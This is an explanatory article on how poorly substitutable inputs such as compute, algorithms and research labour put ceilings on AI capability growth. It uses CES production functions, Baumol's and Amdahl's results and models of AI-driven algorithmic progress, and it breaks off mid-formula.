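# Growth ceilings on AI capability when its inputs are poor substitutes

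## What are the inputs to AI capability, and when are they poor substitutes?

The inputs to AI capability are computing power, algorithms, data and researchers' work. A growth ceiling limits how fast capability can improve in the long run when one input grows slowly and the others cannot replace it. Growth in capability then falls towards the growth rate of the slow input, however fast the others grow. The idea comes from the economics of production, where economists apply it to factories and whole economies. It is now a main point of dispute about how quickly AI could advance once AI systems do much of the research.

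### The inputs and how they connect

Some inputs act directly on the finished system. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train the final model. *Data* is the material the model learns from. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. According to the paper, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such gains can come from mundane changes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions removing duplicated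 text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency are the *capability inputs*. Algorithmic efficiency differs from the other two in that nobody can buy it off the shelf. Research produces it, and research has inputs of its own: human researchers, AI systems that do research work, and *experimental compute*, the computing power that goes into testing ideas. AI researchers in turn need *inference compute*, which is computing power for running models after training. The connections look like this:

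```
human researchers + AI researchers + experimental compute
      → algorithmic efficiency

algorithmic efficiency + training compute + data
      → AI capability

AI capability + inference compute
      → AI researchers
```

The last line closes a loop, since more capable AI makes for better AI researchers.

Compute appears three times in this scheme, for training, experiments and inference, and these uses compete for much the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. A claim that compute will hold back AI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use. Tadepalli, for example, models only inference compute and says that the model does not cover shortages of training or experimental compute.

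### Effective compute

Better algorithms and more chips both raise capability, so forecasters often fold them into one number. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who triples efficiency and quadruples training compute has twelve times the effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) works with rates close to these, a yearly tripling of efficiency and four- to fivefold growth in training compute, and arrives at growth of over tenfold a year. (Some writers use the term differently. For Tadepalli, and for Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, it refers to inference, and measures how much AI research labour a stock of chips can supply.)

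Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a thousandfold gain in efficiency is worth exactly as much as a thousandfold gain in compute, at every scale and without limit. Cunningham and colleagues call such algorithmic progress "scale-free", but cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that progress has favoured large training runs over small ones. To show how the assumption could fail, they give a deliberately extreme example in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but a further rise to a million adds nothing until the developer gets more training compute.

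Some algorithms depend on scale and some do not, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of each. Multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory, looked unimpressive in 2019 because its inventors tried it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It became important as models grew. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in common use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar split in experiments on small language models. The methods that do not depend on scale together improved performance as much as up to 3.5 times more compute would have, while the scale-dependent ones hurt performance at the smallest sizes and caught up with the baseline as the models got larger. So a developer with a fixed stock of chips could still make progress, though experiments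 on models this small cannot show whether that progress could continue through many factors of ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that the inputs to training are complementary, so we can't simply extrapolate from gains in one of them alone.

### The elasticity of substitution

In a bakery with one oven and two bakers, a third baker helps because the dough is ready sooner and a new batch can go in as soon as the last comes out. A fourth may help a little, but with ten, most of the bakers are waiting for the oven.

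The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which John Hicks introduced in 1932, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that bakers' wages rise by 1% relative to the rent of an oven. A bakery that makes the same amount of bread as cheaply as possible will use more ovens per baker, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. When σ is below one, the ratio rises by less than 1%, so bakers take a larger share of the bakery's spending, and economists call the inputs complements. When σ is above one, the ratio rises by more than 1%, so bakers' share of spending falls, and the inputs are called substitutes. "Poor substitutes" here means inputs with a σ below one.

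Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out two views of what might happen if an AI company got ten times as many researchers overnight but no more chips. Sceptics argue that researchers find out what works in machine learning by running experiments, which take compute, so past some point adding people only lengthens the queue for the machines. The opposing view is that a larger staff could design better experiments, stop the failing ones early, run smaller ones, and tune every part of the software. Both effects are surely real, and the value of σ expresses how they balance.

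Economists use three standard cases as reference points. With *perfect substitutes* (σ infinite), researchers can replace chips at a fixed rate, so a shortage of chips never limits output. With *fixed proportions* (σ = 0), extra researchers are useless without extra chips, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without extra wheels. The *Cobb-Douglas* case (σ = 1) lies between these two. With the number of chips fixed, each 1% increase in researchers raises output by the same percentage. Each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but output has no upper limit.

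The table shows how much faster algorithms would improve in each case and adds an example of poor substitutes. It assumes that, at the start, 1% more researchers or 1% more chips would each speed up progress by 0.5%.

| Case | σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 5.5 times | about 500,000 times |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 3.2 times | 1,000 times |
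| Poor substitutes | 0.5 | 1.8 times | just under 2 times |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | no change | no change |

With ten times the researchers, the speed-up is only modestly larger when σ is 1 than when it is 0.5, and a company might have trouble telling which value applies. With a million times the researchers, the speed-up is a thousandfold when σ is 1 and twofold when σ is 0.5. The speed-up always has a ceiling when σ is below one, though it can be very high if σ is close to one.

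### Three places where substitution can fail

The symbol σ turns up all over the literature on AI progress, and it does not always describe the same pair of inputs.

The inputs to AI capability are training compute, algorithmic efficiency and data, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) can describe how easily one replaces another. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so it assumes a σ of one between them. If the true σ is lower, a fixed amount of training compute may cap capability, as in the extreme example above, where capability stalls at T × T however good the algorithms become. A fixed amount of data could also cap capability.

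The research inputs usually considered are cognitive labour and experimental compute, and Whitfill and Wu look for poor substitution between these two. They suppose that an AI already exists that can replace human researchers perfectly, and ask whether a shortage of research compute would still hold it back. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the extreme case, leaving out labour and letting experimental compute alone drive algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the model. A shortage of either research input limits the *speed* of algorithmic progress. In Forethought's illustration, a ceiling of 100 means that algorithms can improve at most a hundred times faster than today. Capability can still rise quickly under such a ceiling, at least until new ideas become harder to find.

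Poor substitution can also arise among tasks. Research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, choosing which question to pursue and interpreting results, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some share of these tasks and people must do the rest, so the human tasks limit total research even if inference compute is unlimited. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli adopts, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 6 times the all-human level when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. This ceiling rises whenever AI learns to do another task, but a ceiling caused by scarce chips would not.

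The same reasoning applies to the tasks that make up an economy, but in that case the ceiling is on economic output. Output can have a low ceiling even if capability does not. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while the broader abilities that matter to the economy lag behind.

Writers often move between these levels, sometimes without saying so. In one case that Forethought examines, the research group Epoch AI uses an estimate of σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing to judge how much compute would hold back AI research. Forethought objects that a washing-machine factory has no real counterpart to running a smaller experiment, so the manufacturing figure probably makes compute look scarcer than it is. That seems a fair reason to treat the figure as a weak guide, though the objection doesn't provide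 a better estimate.

The levels are easy to confuse, partly because they are connected. Tadepalli starts with tasks that are poor substitutes and derives a formula in which human labour and AI labour are also poor substitutes. But the weights in that formula shift towards AI as it learns more tasks, whereas Whitfill and Wu keep the weights on compute and labour constant. Whitfill and Wu also assume that there are no tasks AI cannot do, while Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute. A value of σ from one paper therefore cannot simply be used in the other.

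### Takeoff, and two measures of capability

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI that does a modest share of cognitive work to AI that far exceeds people. Forecasters measure its length in calendar time, usually months or years, so they have to choose a start and an end point. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) starts takeoff when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends it at 100%. Davidson contrasts this with the definition in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually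 all cognitive tasks, and estimates that this takes 1.5 years at full speed.

A scarce input may not lengthen all these intervals equally, because they start at different points. Davidson's begins when people still do most of the cognitive work, so a shortage of human labour could lengthen takeoff considerably. Bostrom's begins only once AI has matched people, so chips or data are more likely to be the constraint.

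Two measures of capability recur in this literature. The *time horizon*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with 50% probability. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, on which models rank higher if they succeed at harder benchmarks.

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon has a natural unit, which makes their growth rates hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues have to convert the ECI into an exponential to express changes in capability as percentages. Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in capability, even though its doublings are easy to count. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes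 were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

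## Why does growth fall to the rate of the slowest input?

When inputs are poor substitutes, output depends mostly on whichever input is scarcest. An input that grows slowly becomes scarcer relative to the others every year, so in the long run its growth rate is the one that counts. Economists usually prove this with the *CES function*. The initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ is the same at every mix of inputs. With C for AI capability and X₁, X₂ and so on for the inputs, the function is

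```
C = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)
```

The a's are weights that add up to one. The *substitution parameter* ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when the inputs are complements. A σ of 0.5 gives a ρ of −1, and a σ of 0.9 gives about −0.11. Measuring every input relative to its level today makes each X start at 1, and C as well.

The function is a kind of average. Benjamin Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that it includes the arithmetic mean (ρ = 1), the geometric mean (ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case), the harmonic mean (ρ = −1) and, in the limit as ρ falls towards minus infinity, the smallest input. The average moves closer to the smallest input as ρ falls.

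### The derivation

An input's *share*, written s, is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in that input alone. Differentiating the CES function gives

```
s₁ = a₁X₁^ρ / (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)
```

and the same form for the other inputs. The shares add up to one, and at the start, when every X is 1, they equal the weights. If the inputs grow at rates g₁, g₂ and so on, each contributes its growth rate multiplied by its share:

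```
growth of C = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …
```

Output growth is a weighted average of the inputs' growth rates. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, each input's weight is its share of the budget, so if machines account for 30% of a laboratory's research budget, making them 1% more productive speeds up research by 0.3% in the short run.

The weights in this average change over time. Dividing one share by another gives

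```
s₁/s₂ = (a₁/a₂) × (X₁/X₂)^ρ
```

The ratio X₁/X₂ grows at the rate g₁ − g₂, so the ratio of the shares grows at ρ × (g₁ − g₂). If input 1 grows more slowly than input 2 and ρ is negative, this product is positive, and input 1's share keeps rising relative to input 2's. If input 1 is the slowest of all, the same is true against every other input, so its share tends to one, the other shares tend to zero, and the growth rate of C tends to g₁. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, state the result for complementary inputs in general and note that economists sometimes call it the "Baumol condition", after William Baumol.

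Household budgets show the same effect. Trammell and Korinek note that people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was much scarcer, because other goods are a poor substitute for it.

When ρ is zero, the inputs' shares stay constant. Output then grows at a fixed weighted average of the inputs' growth rates, and a slow input holds growth back by the same amount forever. When ρ is positive, the fastest-growing input's share approaches one, and output growth rises towards that input's rate.

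The word "ceiling" needs some care here. When ρ is negative, output always grows faster than the slowest input, and the gap closes only in the limit. What output cannot do is stay ahead by any fixed margin. All the terms in the CES function are positive and the exponent 1/ρ is negative, so leaving out every term except the slow input's can only raise the result. Hence

```
C ≤ a₁^(1/ρ) × X₁
```

Capability can never exceed a fixed multiple of the slow input, even if all the other inputs became infinite overnight.

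### How long it takes

The limit says nothing about timing. With two inputs, the odds of the slow input's share, s/(1 − s), grow at a constant rate, and they rise tenfold every

```
ln 10 / (|ρ| × growth gap) years
```

where ln 10 is about 2.3 and the growth gap is the difference between the two growth rates. These rates are in log points, meaning the yearly rise in the natural logarithm. An input growing at 1.4 log points a year multiplies by about 4.1 every year, which is close to the recent growth of training compute. An input growing at 0.3 log points rises by 35% a year.

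Suppose that capability depends on two such inputs and that they start with equal shares. The gap is 1.1 log points. Capability at first grows at 0.85 log points a year, halfway between the two, and then follows a path that depends on σ:

| σ | ρ | Growth at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
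| 0.7 | −0.43 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.40 |

At a σ of 0.5, the odds rise tenfold every 2.1 years. Growth halves within two years and is almost down to the slow input's rate after four. At a σ of 0.9, a tenfold rise takes 19 years, and capability is still growing nearly twice as fast as the slow input after a decade. A forecaster who knows only that σ is below one can therefore predict that growth will fall toward the slow input's rate, but not whether it will get there soon enough to matter.

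The starting share matters too. If the slow input starts with a share of 1%, the two inputs take a little over four years to reach equal shares at a σ of 0.5, and almost 38 years at a σ of 0.9. A developer could easily miss such a bottleneck early on, because doubling the slow input would raise capability by less than 1%.

Speeding up the fast input also makes the slowdown come sooner. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the fast input grows at 2.8 log points a year instead of 1.4. Capability grows much faster at first, at 1.55 log points a year, but after two years its growth has fallen to 0.32, below the 0.41 in the original example. Capability is then only about 10% higher than in that example, even though the developer has about 16 times as much of the fast input.

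### When one input stops growing

If the slow input does not grow at all, X₁ stays at 1 and the bound above becomes a *level ceiling*:

```
highest possible C = a₁^(1/ρ)
```

Here a₁ is the fixed input's starting share. Forethought uses this formula to find the maximum speed of algorithmic progress when compute is fixed and cognitive labour grows without limit, assuming a starting share of 50% for each. The table gives those values in the middle column and adds the results for two other starting shares.

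| ρ | σ | Fixed input starts at 25% | Fixed input starts at 50% | Fixed input starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 16 | 4 | 1.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 32 | about 6 | 2.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1,024 | 32 | 4.2 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | about 10,000 | 102 | 6.8 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 1 million | 1,024 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When ρ is near zero, small differences in ρ have a large effect on the ceiling, and so do differences in the starting share. At a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is about 4 if compute starts with a share of 75%, and over 1,000 if it starts with 25%. People who agree on ρ can therefore still expect very different ceilings if they disagree about the share. The share is easier to observe than ρ, because a company that spends efficiently divides its budget among inputs in proportion to their shares.

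A high ceiling may also be so far away that it hardly matters. With equal starting shares and a ρ of −0.2, reaching half of the 32-fold ceiling takes about 14,000 times as much labour. With a ρ of −0.1, reaching half of the 1,024-fold ceiling takes about 280 billion times as much.

A negative ρ affects progress long before it nears the ceiling. By the formula, a thousand times the cognitive labour makes progress about 10 times faster when ρ is −0.2 and 32 times faster when it is 0. That difference seems substantial, although Forethought concludes that the choice between these values makes no big difference while cognitive labour grows by up to a factor of a thousand. With a hundred thousand times the labour, progress is about 20 times faster when ρ is −0.2 and 316 times faster when it is 0.

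The level ceiling also limits how much a fast input can contribute when the slow one keeps growing. In the example with growth rates of 1.4 and 0.3, capability eventually grows at 0.3 log points a year, as it would if both inputs had always grown at the slow rate. The fast input's extra growth only produces a one-off gain in level, by a factor of a₁^(1/ρ). This factor is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 512 when σ is 0.9, with the larger gain spread over several decades.

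All these results assume that σ stays the same even at mixes of inputs far from any yet observed. Trammell and Korinek note that σ between labour and capital may not be constant, and could be high when one of them is abundant and low when the other is. The long-run outcome depends on σ at very lopsided mixes. If σ rises above one there and stays above it, the ceiling disappears, whatever σ is today.

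### Adding up times and costs

Some forecasts of AI progress contain no CES function but are equivalent to one. Suppose that a research project has two steps, done one after the other, and that a team could finish A₁ projects a year if it had only the first step to do, and A₂ if it had only the second. The time per project is the sum of the times for the two steps, so the number of projects a year, A, satisfies

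```
1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂
```

This is the CES function with a ρ of −1, or a σ of 0.5. The weights here are both 1 instead of a half, which only changes the units. If each step takes three months, the team completes two projects a year. If AI then makes one of the steps instantaneous, it completes four. This doubling matches the first row of the table above.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies it to professional work. If a fraction f of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can go at most 1/f times faster, however fast the rest becomes. For example, if a quarter of the work can't be sped up, the job can go at most four times faster. The 1/f limit is the level ceiling with ρ at −1 and f as the starting share.

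Anyone who forecasts by adding up durations is therefore assuming a σ of 0.5, perhaps unknowingly. The assumption fits if each step takes a fixed amount of work and the steps happen one after another. If the steps run at the same time and the project takes as long as the slowest one, the inputs are in fixed proportions and σ is zero. If a team can do more of the fast step and less of the slow one, for instance by planning longer and running fewer experiments, σ is above 0.5.

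Costs add up in the same way as times. Suppose research needs several tasks in fixed proportions, but a laboratory can move money freely between them. The cost of a unit of research is the sum of the costs of its tasks. When one task becomes cheaper, the laboratory spends what it saves on all of them. So although σ between the tasks is zero, research depends on the *productivity* of each task as it would if σ were 0.5.

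Benjamin Jones works out the general case, in which the tasks have an elasticity of substitution σ and the laboratory divides a fixed budget among them as well as it can. Rewritten in terms of σ, his formula for the rate of progress is again a CES function, but of the tasks' productivities, and with exponent σ − 1 instead of ρ. The exponent lies between −1 and 0 when σ is between 0 and 1. Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0, which gives the lowest ceiling, and the ceiling rises with σ.

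To turn a published σ into a ceiling, a reader has to know whether resources can move between tasks, because that determines which exponent to use. With a σ of 0.61 and half of the tasks automated, Tadepalli's limit is about 6 times the all-human level. This matches an exponent of σ − 1, or −0.39, because people can all move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If the people working on each task had to stay where they were, the right exponent would be ρ, or −0.64, and the limit would be about 3 times the all-human level.

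### Returns to scale and the unit of capability

So far, doubling every input has doubled capability, which economists call constant returns to scale. Research may well fall short of this, for example because teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. A more general form of the function allows for that:

```
C = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(k/ρ)
```

Doubling all the inputs now multiplies C by 2^k. The ratio between any two inputs' shares still changes at the rate ρ × (g₁ − g₂), so the slow input comes to dominate as fast as before. But long-run growth is now k times the slow input's growth rate, so if k is above one, output can keep growing faster than its slowest input indefinitely. The level ceiling becomes a₁^(k/ρ). If k is 0.5, a ceiling of 32 falls to about 6.

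Changing the scale of capability has the same effect as changing k. If one analyst measures capability as C and another as C², the second finds twice the growth rate for the same progress. Neither is wrong, because capability has no natural scale. Similarly, the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues report for the ECI depend on how many points they count as a given percentage increase. So a claim that capability cannot grow faster than 30% a year in the long run means little without a specified scale.

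The elasticity of substitution does not have this problem. It depends on which combinations of inputs produce the same capability, for example on how many extra chips would make up for the loss of ten researchers. Two combinations that are equal on one scale are equal on every other scale that ranks systems in the same order. The choice of scale does not affect the speed of convergence either, because that depends only on ρ and the growth of the inputs. Squaring the scale doubles the figures in the growth table above, from 0.85 and 0.41 to 1.70 and 0.82, but growth still halves in two years.

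The units of the *inputs* do matter. If an analyst measured both inputs on squared scales, a ρ of −1 would become −0.5 and σ would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. This isn't a problem for chips, which have an obvious unit, but it is for research labour, because there is no obvious way to say how many average researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

### Where the idea came from

Baumol (1967) wrote *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* to explain why city governments, universities and theatres kept getting more expensive to run. In manufacturing, output per hour of work rises year after year, but in some services the labour is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to a performance that used less. If wages rise together in both sectors, the cost of live music must rise without limit relative to that of manufactured goods.

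Baumol then considered what would happen if people kept buying the two kinds of output in the same proportion. More and more workers would have to move into the stagnant sector. If productivity grew at a rate r in manufacturing and not at all in services, the economy would grow at r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where t is time and K depends on the proportion between the two outputs. This growth rate falls towards zero, along the same curve as a CES function with a ρ of −1 and one input held constant. The productivities combine as in Amdahl's law because the outputs are in fixed proportions but labour can move between the sectors. Baumol did not think that every service would follow this path. When customers can do without something, such as fine handmade pottery, they buy less of it and it may almost disappear.

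In Baumol's model, the odds take 115 years to rise tenfold if productivity in the progressive sector grows at 2% a year. In the AI example, they take about two years at the same ρ, because the growth gap is 55 times as large. The mechanism is the same, but its effect, which economists look for over generations, could appear in AI within a few product cycles.

Another line of work began with failures in single steps of production. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its model, each worker's skill is the fraction of the product's value that survives the worker's task, and output depends on these fractions multiplied together. If ten workers each preserve 95% of the value, the product keeps only 60% of it. Hiring more workers can't make up for low skill, just as two mediocre chefs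 can't replace a good one. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) traces the same mechanism to a 1957 paper by William Shockley on researchers' productivity.

Kremer's function has a different kind of ceiling, which exists because no task can be done better than perfectly. If one worker preserves only half of the product's value, the product is worth half of what it could be, even if every other task is done perfectly. The weights never shift towards the weakest task, because a 1% improvement in any task raises output by 1%, however well the others are done.

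Charles Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, replaced the multiplication with a CES function, which made the strength of the weak links a number that economists could vary. He wanted to explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. A sock factory with knitting machines but no reliable electricity produces few socks, and transport or raw materials cannot replace the electricity. However, the effect proved hard to quantify. Jones notes in his 2010 draft that it often turned out smaller than one might expect, partly because firms can find ways to substitute.

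*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies these ideas to AI. It models research as a CES function of many tasks with a negative ρ, where machines perform the automated tasks and people perform the rest. If the number of machines grows while the set of automated tasks stays the same, the human tasks become the limit, and research output ends up proportional to the number of researchers. Automating more tasks lets researchers concentrate on the ones that remain. As long as existing knowledge doesn't make new ideas too easy to find, this raises the level of technology but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

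In the same model, if σ is one, a single round of automation raises the growth rate permanently. If σ is above one, research does not need people, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions even if nobody automates another task. Aghion and colleagues also found that even when inputs are complements, growth continues if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on an ever smaller set of tasks, so the effective supply of the scarce input grows exponentially.

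Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much the United States would have grown if machines and people had improved at their historical rates since 1950 but machines had taken over no new tasks. In private business, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify the tasks that machines took over each year. The model also assumes that tasks are poor substitutes, so the result does not test that assumption. If the figure is roughly right, most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than improving them at the tasks they already had.

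## What happens when AI improves its own inputs?

In the examples so far, each input grew independently of the others. AI that can do research changes this, because better algorithms then do more of the research work that improves algorithms. This loop may accelerate, or an input it cannot increase may hold it back. The outcome depends on how substitutable the inputs are and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

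### The conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu describe the speed of algorithmic progress with one equation:

```
dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ
```

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labour and θ is a constant. F is a CES function that combines K and L into research effort, with a weight of γ on compute and 1 − γ on labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one, to allow for duplicated work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the next discovery. If φ is one, the same research effort always raises efficiency by the same percentage. If φ is below one, that percentage shrinks as A rises because ideas get harder to find, and if φ is above one, the percentage grows as A rises.

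Suppose a company has an AI that can do everything a human researcher does, and each copy needs a certain amount of inference compute. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so AI labour is proportional to A. Whitfill and Wu hold everything else constant, including all physical compute, and ask whether growth becomes explosive, which would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Growth is explosive if the growth rate of A keeps rising until A becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since something outside the model would limit growth first.

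Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

```
growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × F(K, L)^λ
```

Once AI copies far outnumber the human researchers, L grows in step with A. If research effort then grows like A^m, the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ − 1 + λm), and it keeps rising if φ + λm is above one. The value of m depends on σ:

| σ between compute and labour | Research effort when A doubles, in the long run | Condition for an explosion |
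|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | levels off (m = 0) | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | rises by a factor of 2^(1 − γ) (m = 1 − γ) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | doubles (m = 1) | φ + λ > 1 |

The condition in the first row is much harder to meet than the others, because AI labour does nothing to help meet it. If φ were above one, a fixed number of human researchers with a fixed stock of chips could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and the evidence supports them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the equivalent of φ is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below one. The condition in the last row is easier to meet. If φ and λ are both 0.6, for example, ideas get harder to find quite quickly, but the growing AI workforce more than makes up for it. So in this model a σ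 below one all but rules out a software intelligence explosion, while a σ above one leaves it possible. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of one.

The conditions describe the limit, so a σ of 0.99 and a σ of 1.01 lead to very different futures even though the two paths can look alike for a long time. At any moment, a 1% rise in A adds 1% to AI labour and therefore s% to research effort, where s is labour's share. Progress speeds up while φ + λs is above one. When σ is below one, s falls as AI labour becomes abundant, so growth can accelerate for a while and then slow down.

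The next table shows how long this takes if φ is 0.8, λ is 0.6, AI does nearly all the research work, and labour and compute start with equal shares. Under these assumptions, progress speeds up until labour's share has fallen to a third.

| σ | Gain in A when growth peaks | Peak growth rate, relative to the start | Gain in A when growth is back at its starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.03 times | 4.2 times |
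| 0.83 | 32 times | 1.19 times | about 1,400 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 1.36 times | about 440,000 times |
| 1 | no peak | no limit | never |

With a σ of 0.9, progress accelerates until efficiency has risen 512-fold, not far short of the 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026. But the acceleration is mild, because poor substitution weakens the loop long before it makes progress slow down. With a σ of 1, growth at the same point would be 1.87 times its starting rate and still rising.

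### Growth after the loop runs out

When σ and φ are both below one and compute is constant, research effort has an upper limit and each further gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last, so the growth rate of A falls towards zero. Efficiency still has no ceiling. With constant research effort, A eventually grows like t^(1/(1 − φ)), where t is time. If φ is 0.8, this is the fifth power of time, and the growth rate halves whenever the elapsed time doubles.

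If compute keeps growing, A settles at a steady growth rate instead. The rate can stay constant only if growing research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of new ideas, which requires

```
long-run growth of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth of the slowest research input
```

If all uses of compute grow at the same rate, AI labour can't be the slowest-growing input here, because it grows with both inference compute and A. Experimental compute therefore determines the long-run growth rate. AI researchers raise that rate only if the number of human researchers had been growing more slowly than experimental compute. Otherwise they produce a one-off gain in level, like the fast-growing input in the earlier example.

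The multiplier λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research. If φ is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, the multiplier is 3, so algorithmic efficiency grows three times as fast as experimental compute, measured in log points. Economists usually estimate the multiplier by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research inputs, which is valid if both growth rates have been fairly steady. Tadepalli lists published estimates for language models, computer vision and computer chess, with central values between 0.8 and 4. The growth ceiling could therefore be slightly below the growth rate of the slowest research input or well above it.

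### When AI can do only part of the research

Tadepalli considers the period before AI can fully replace human researchers, and objects to models that count researchers in interchangeable units. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough weak AIs would equal a strong one.

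Tadepalli therefore lets AI contribute in two ways. Its *task share* (Tadepalli's "capability") is the fraction of research tasks it can do at all, and its *inference efficiency* (Tadepalli's "efficiency") is how much research it supplies per unit of compute on those tasks. The company has a fixed number of human researchers and chips, which it divides among the tasks as well as it can.

With a σ of 0.61 between tasks, the model's formula gives the following amounts of total research, as multiples of what the human researchers could do alone. "AI labour" is inference compute multiplied by inference efficiency, in units of human researchers.

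| Share of tasks that AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human workforce | AI labour 1,000 times the human workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | about 960 |

In the top row, a hundred times more AI labour raises research by only about a third because people still have to do half the tasks, which is Baumol's effect again. In the left-hand column, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares inference efficiency to population growth, because without it the number of AI researchers stays constant, and a constant number can't sustain exponential growth when ideas get harder to find.

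Total research can never exceed either of two limits:

```
limit from human tasks = human researchers × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))
limit from labour supply = human researchers + AI labour
```

Here h is the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks h by μ% and raises inference efficiency by η%. The first limit then rises by μ/(1 − σ)% and the second eventually by η%. In the long run, research grows in line with whichever limit rises more slowly. Allowing for duplicated work and harder ideas, as in Whitfill and Wu's equation, gives two returns:

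```
task-share return = λμ / ((1 − σ)(1 − φ))
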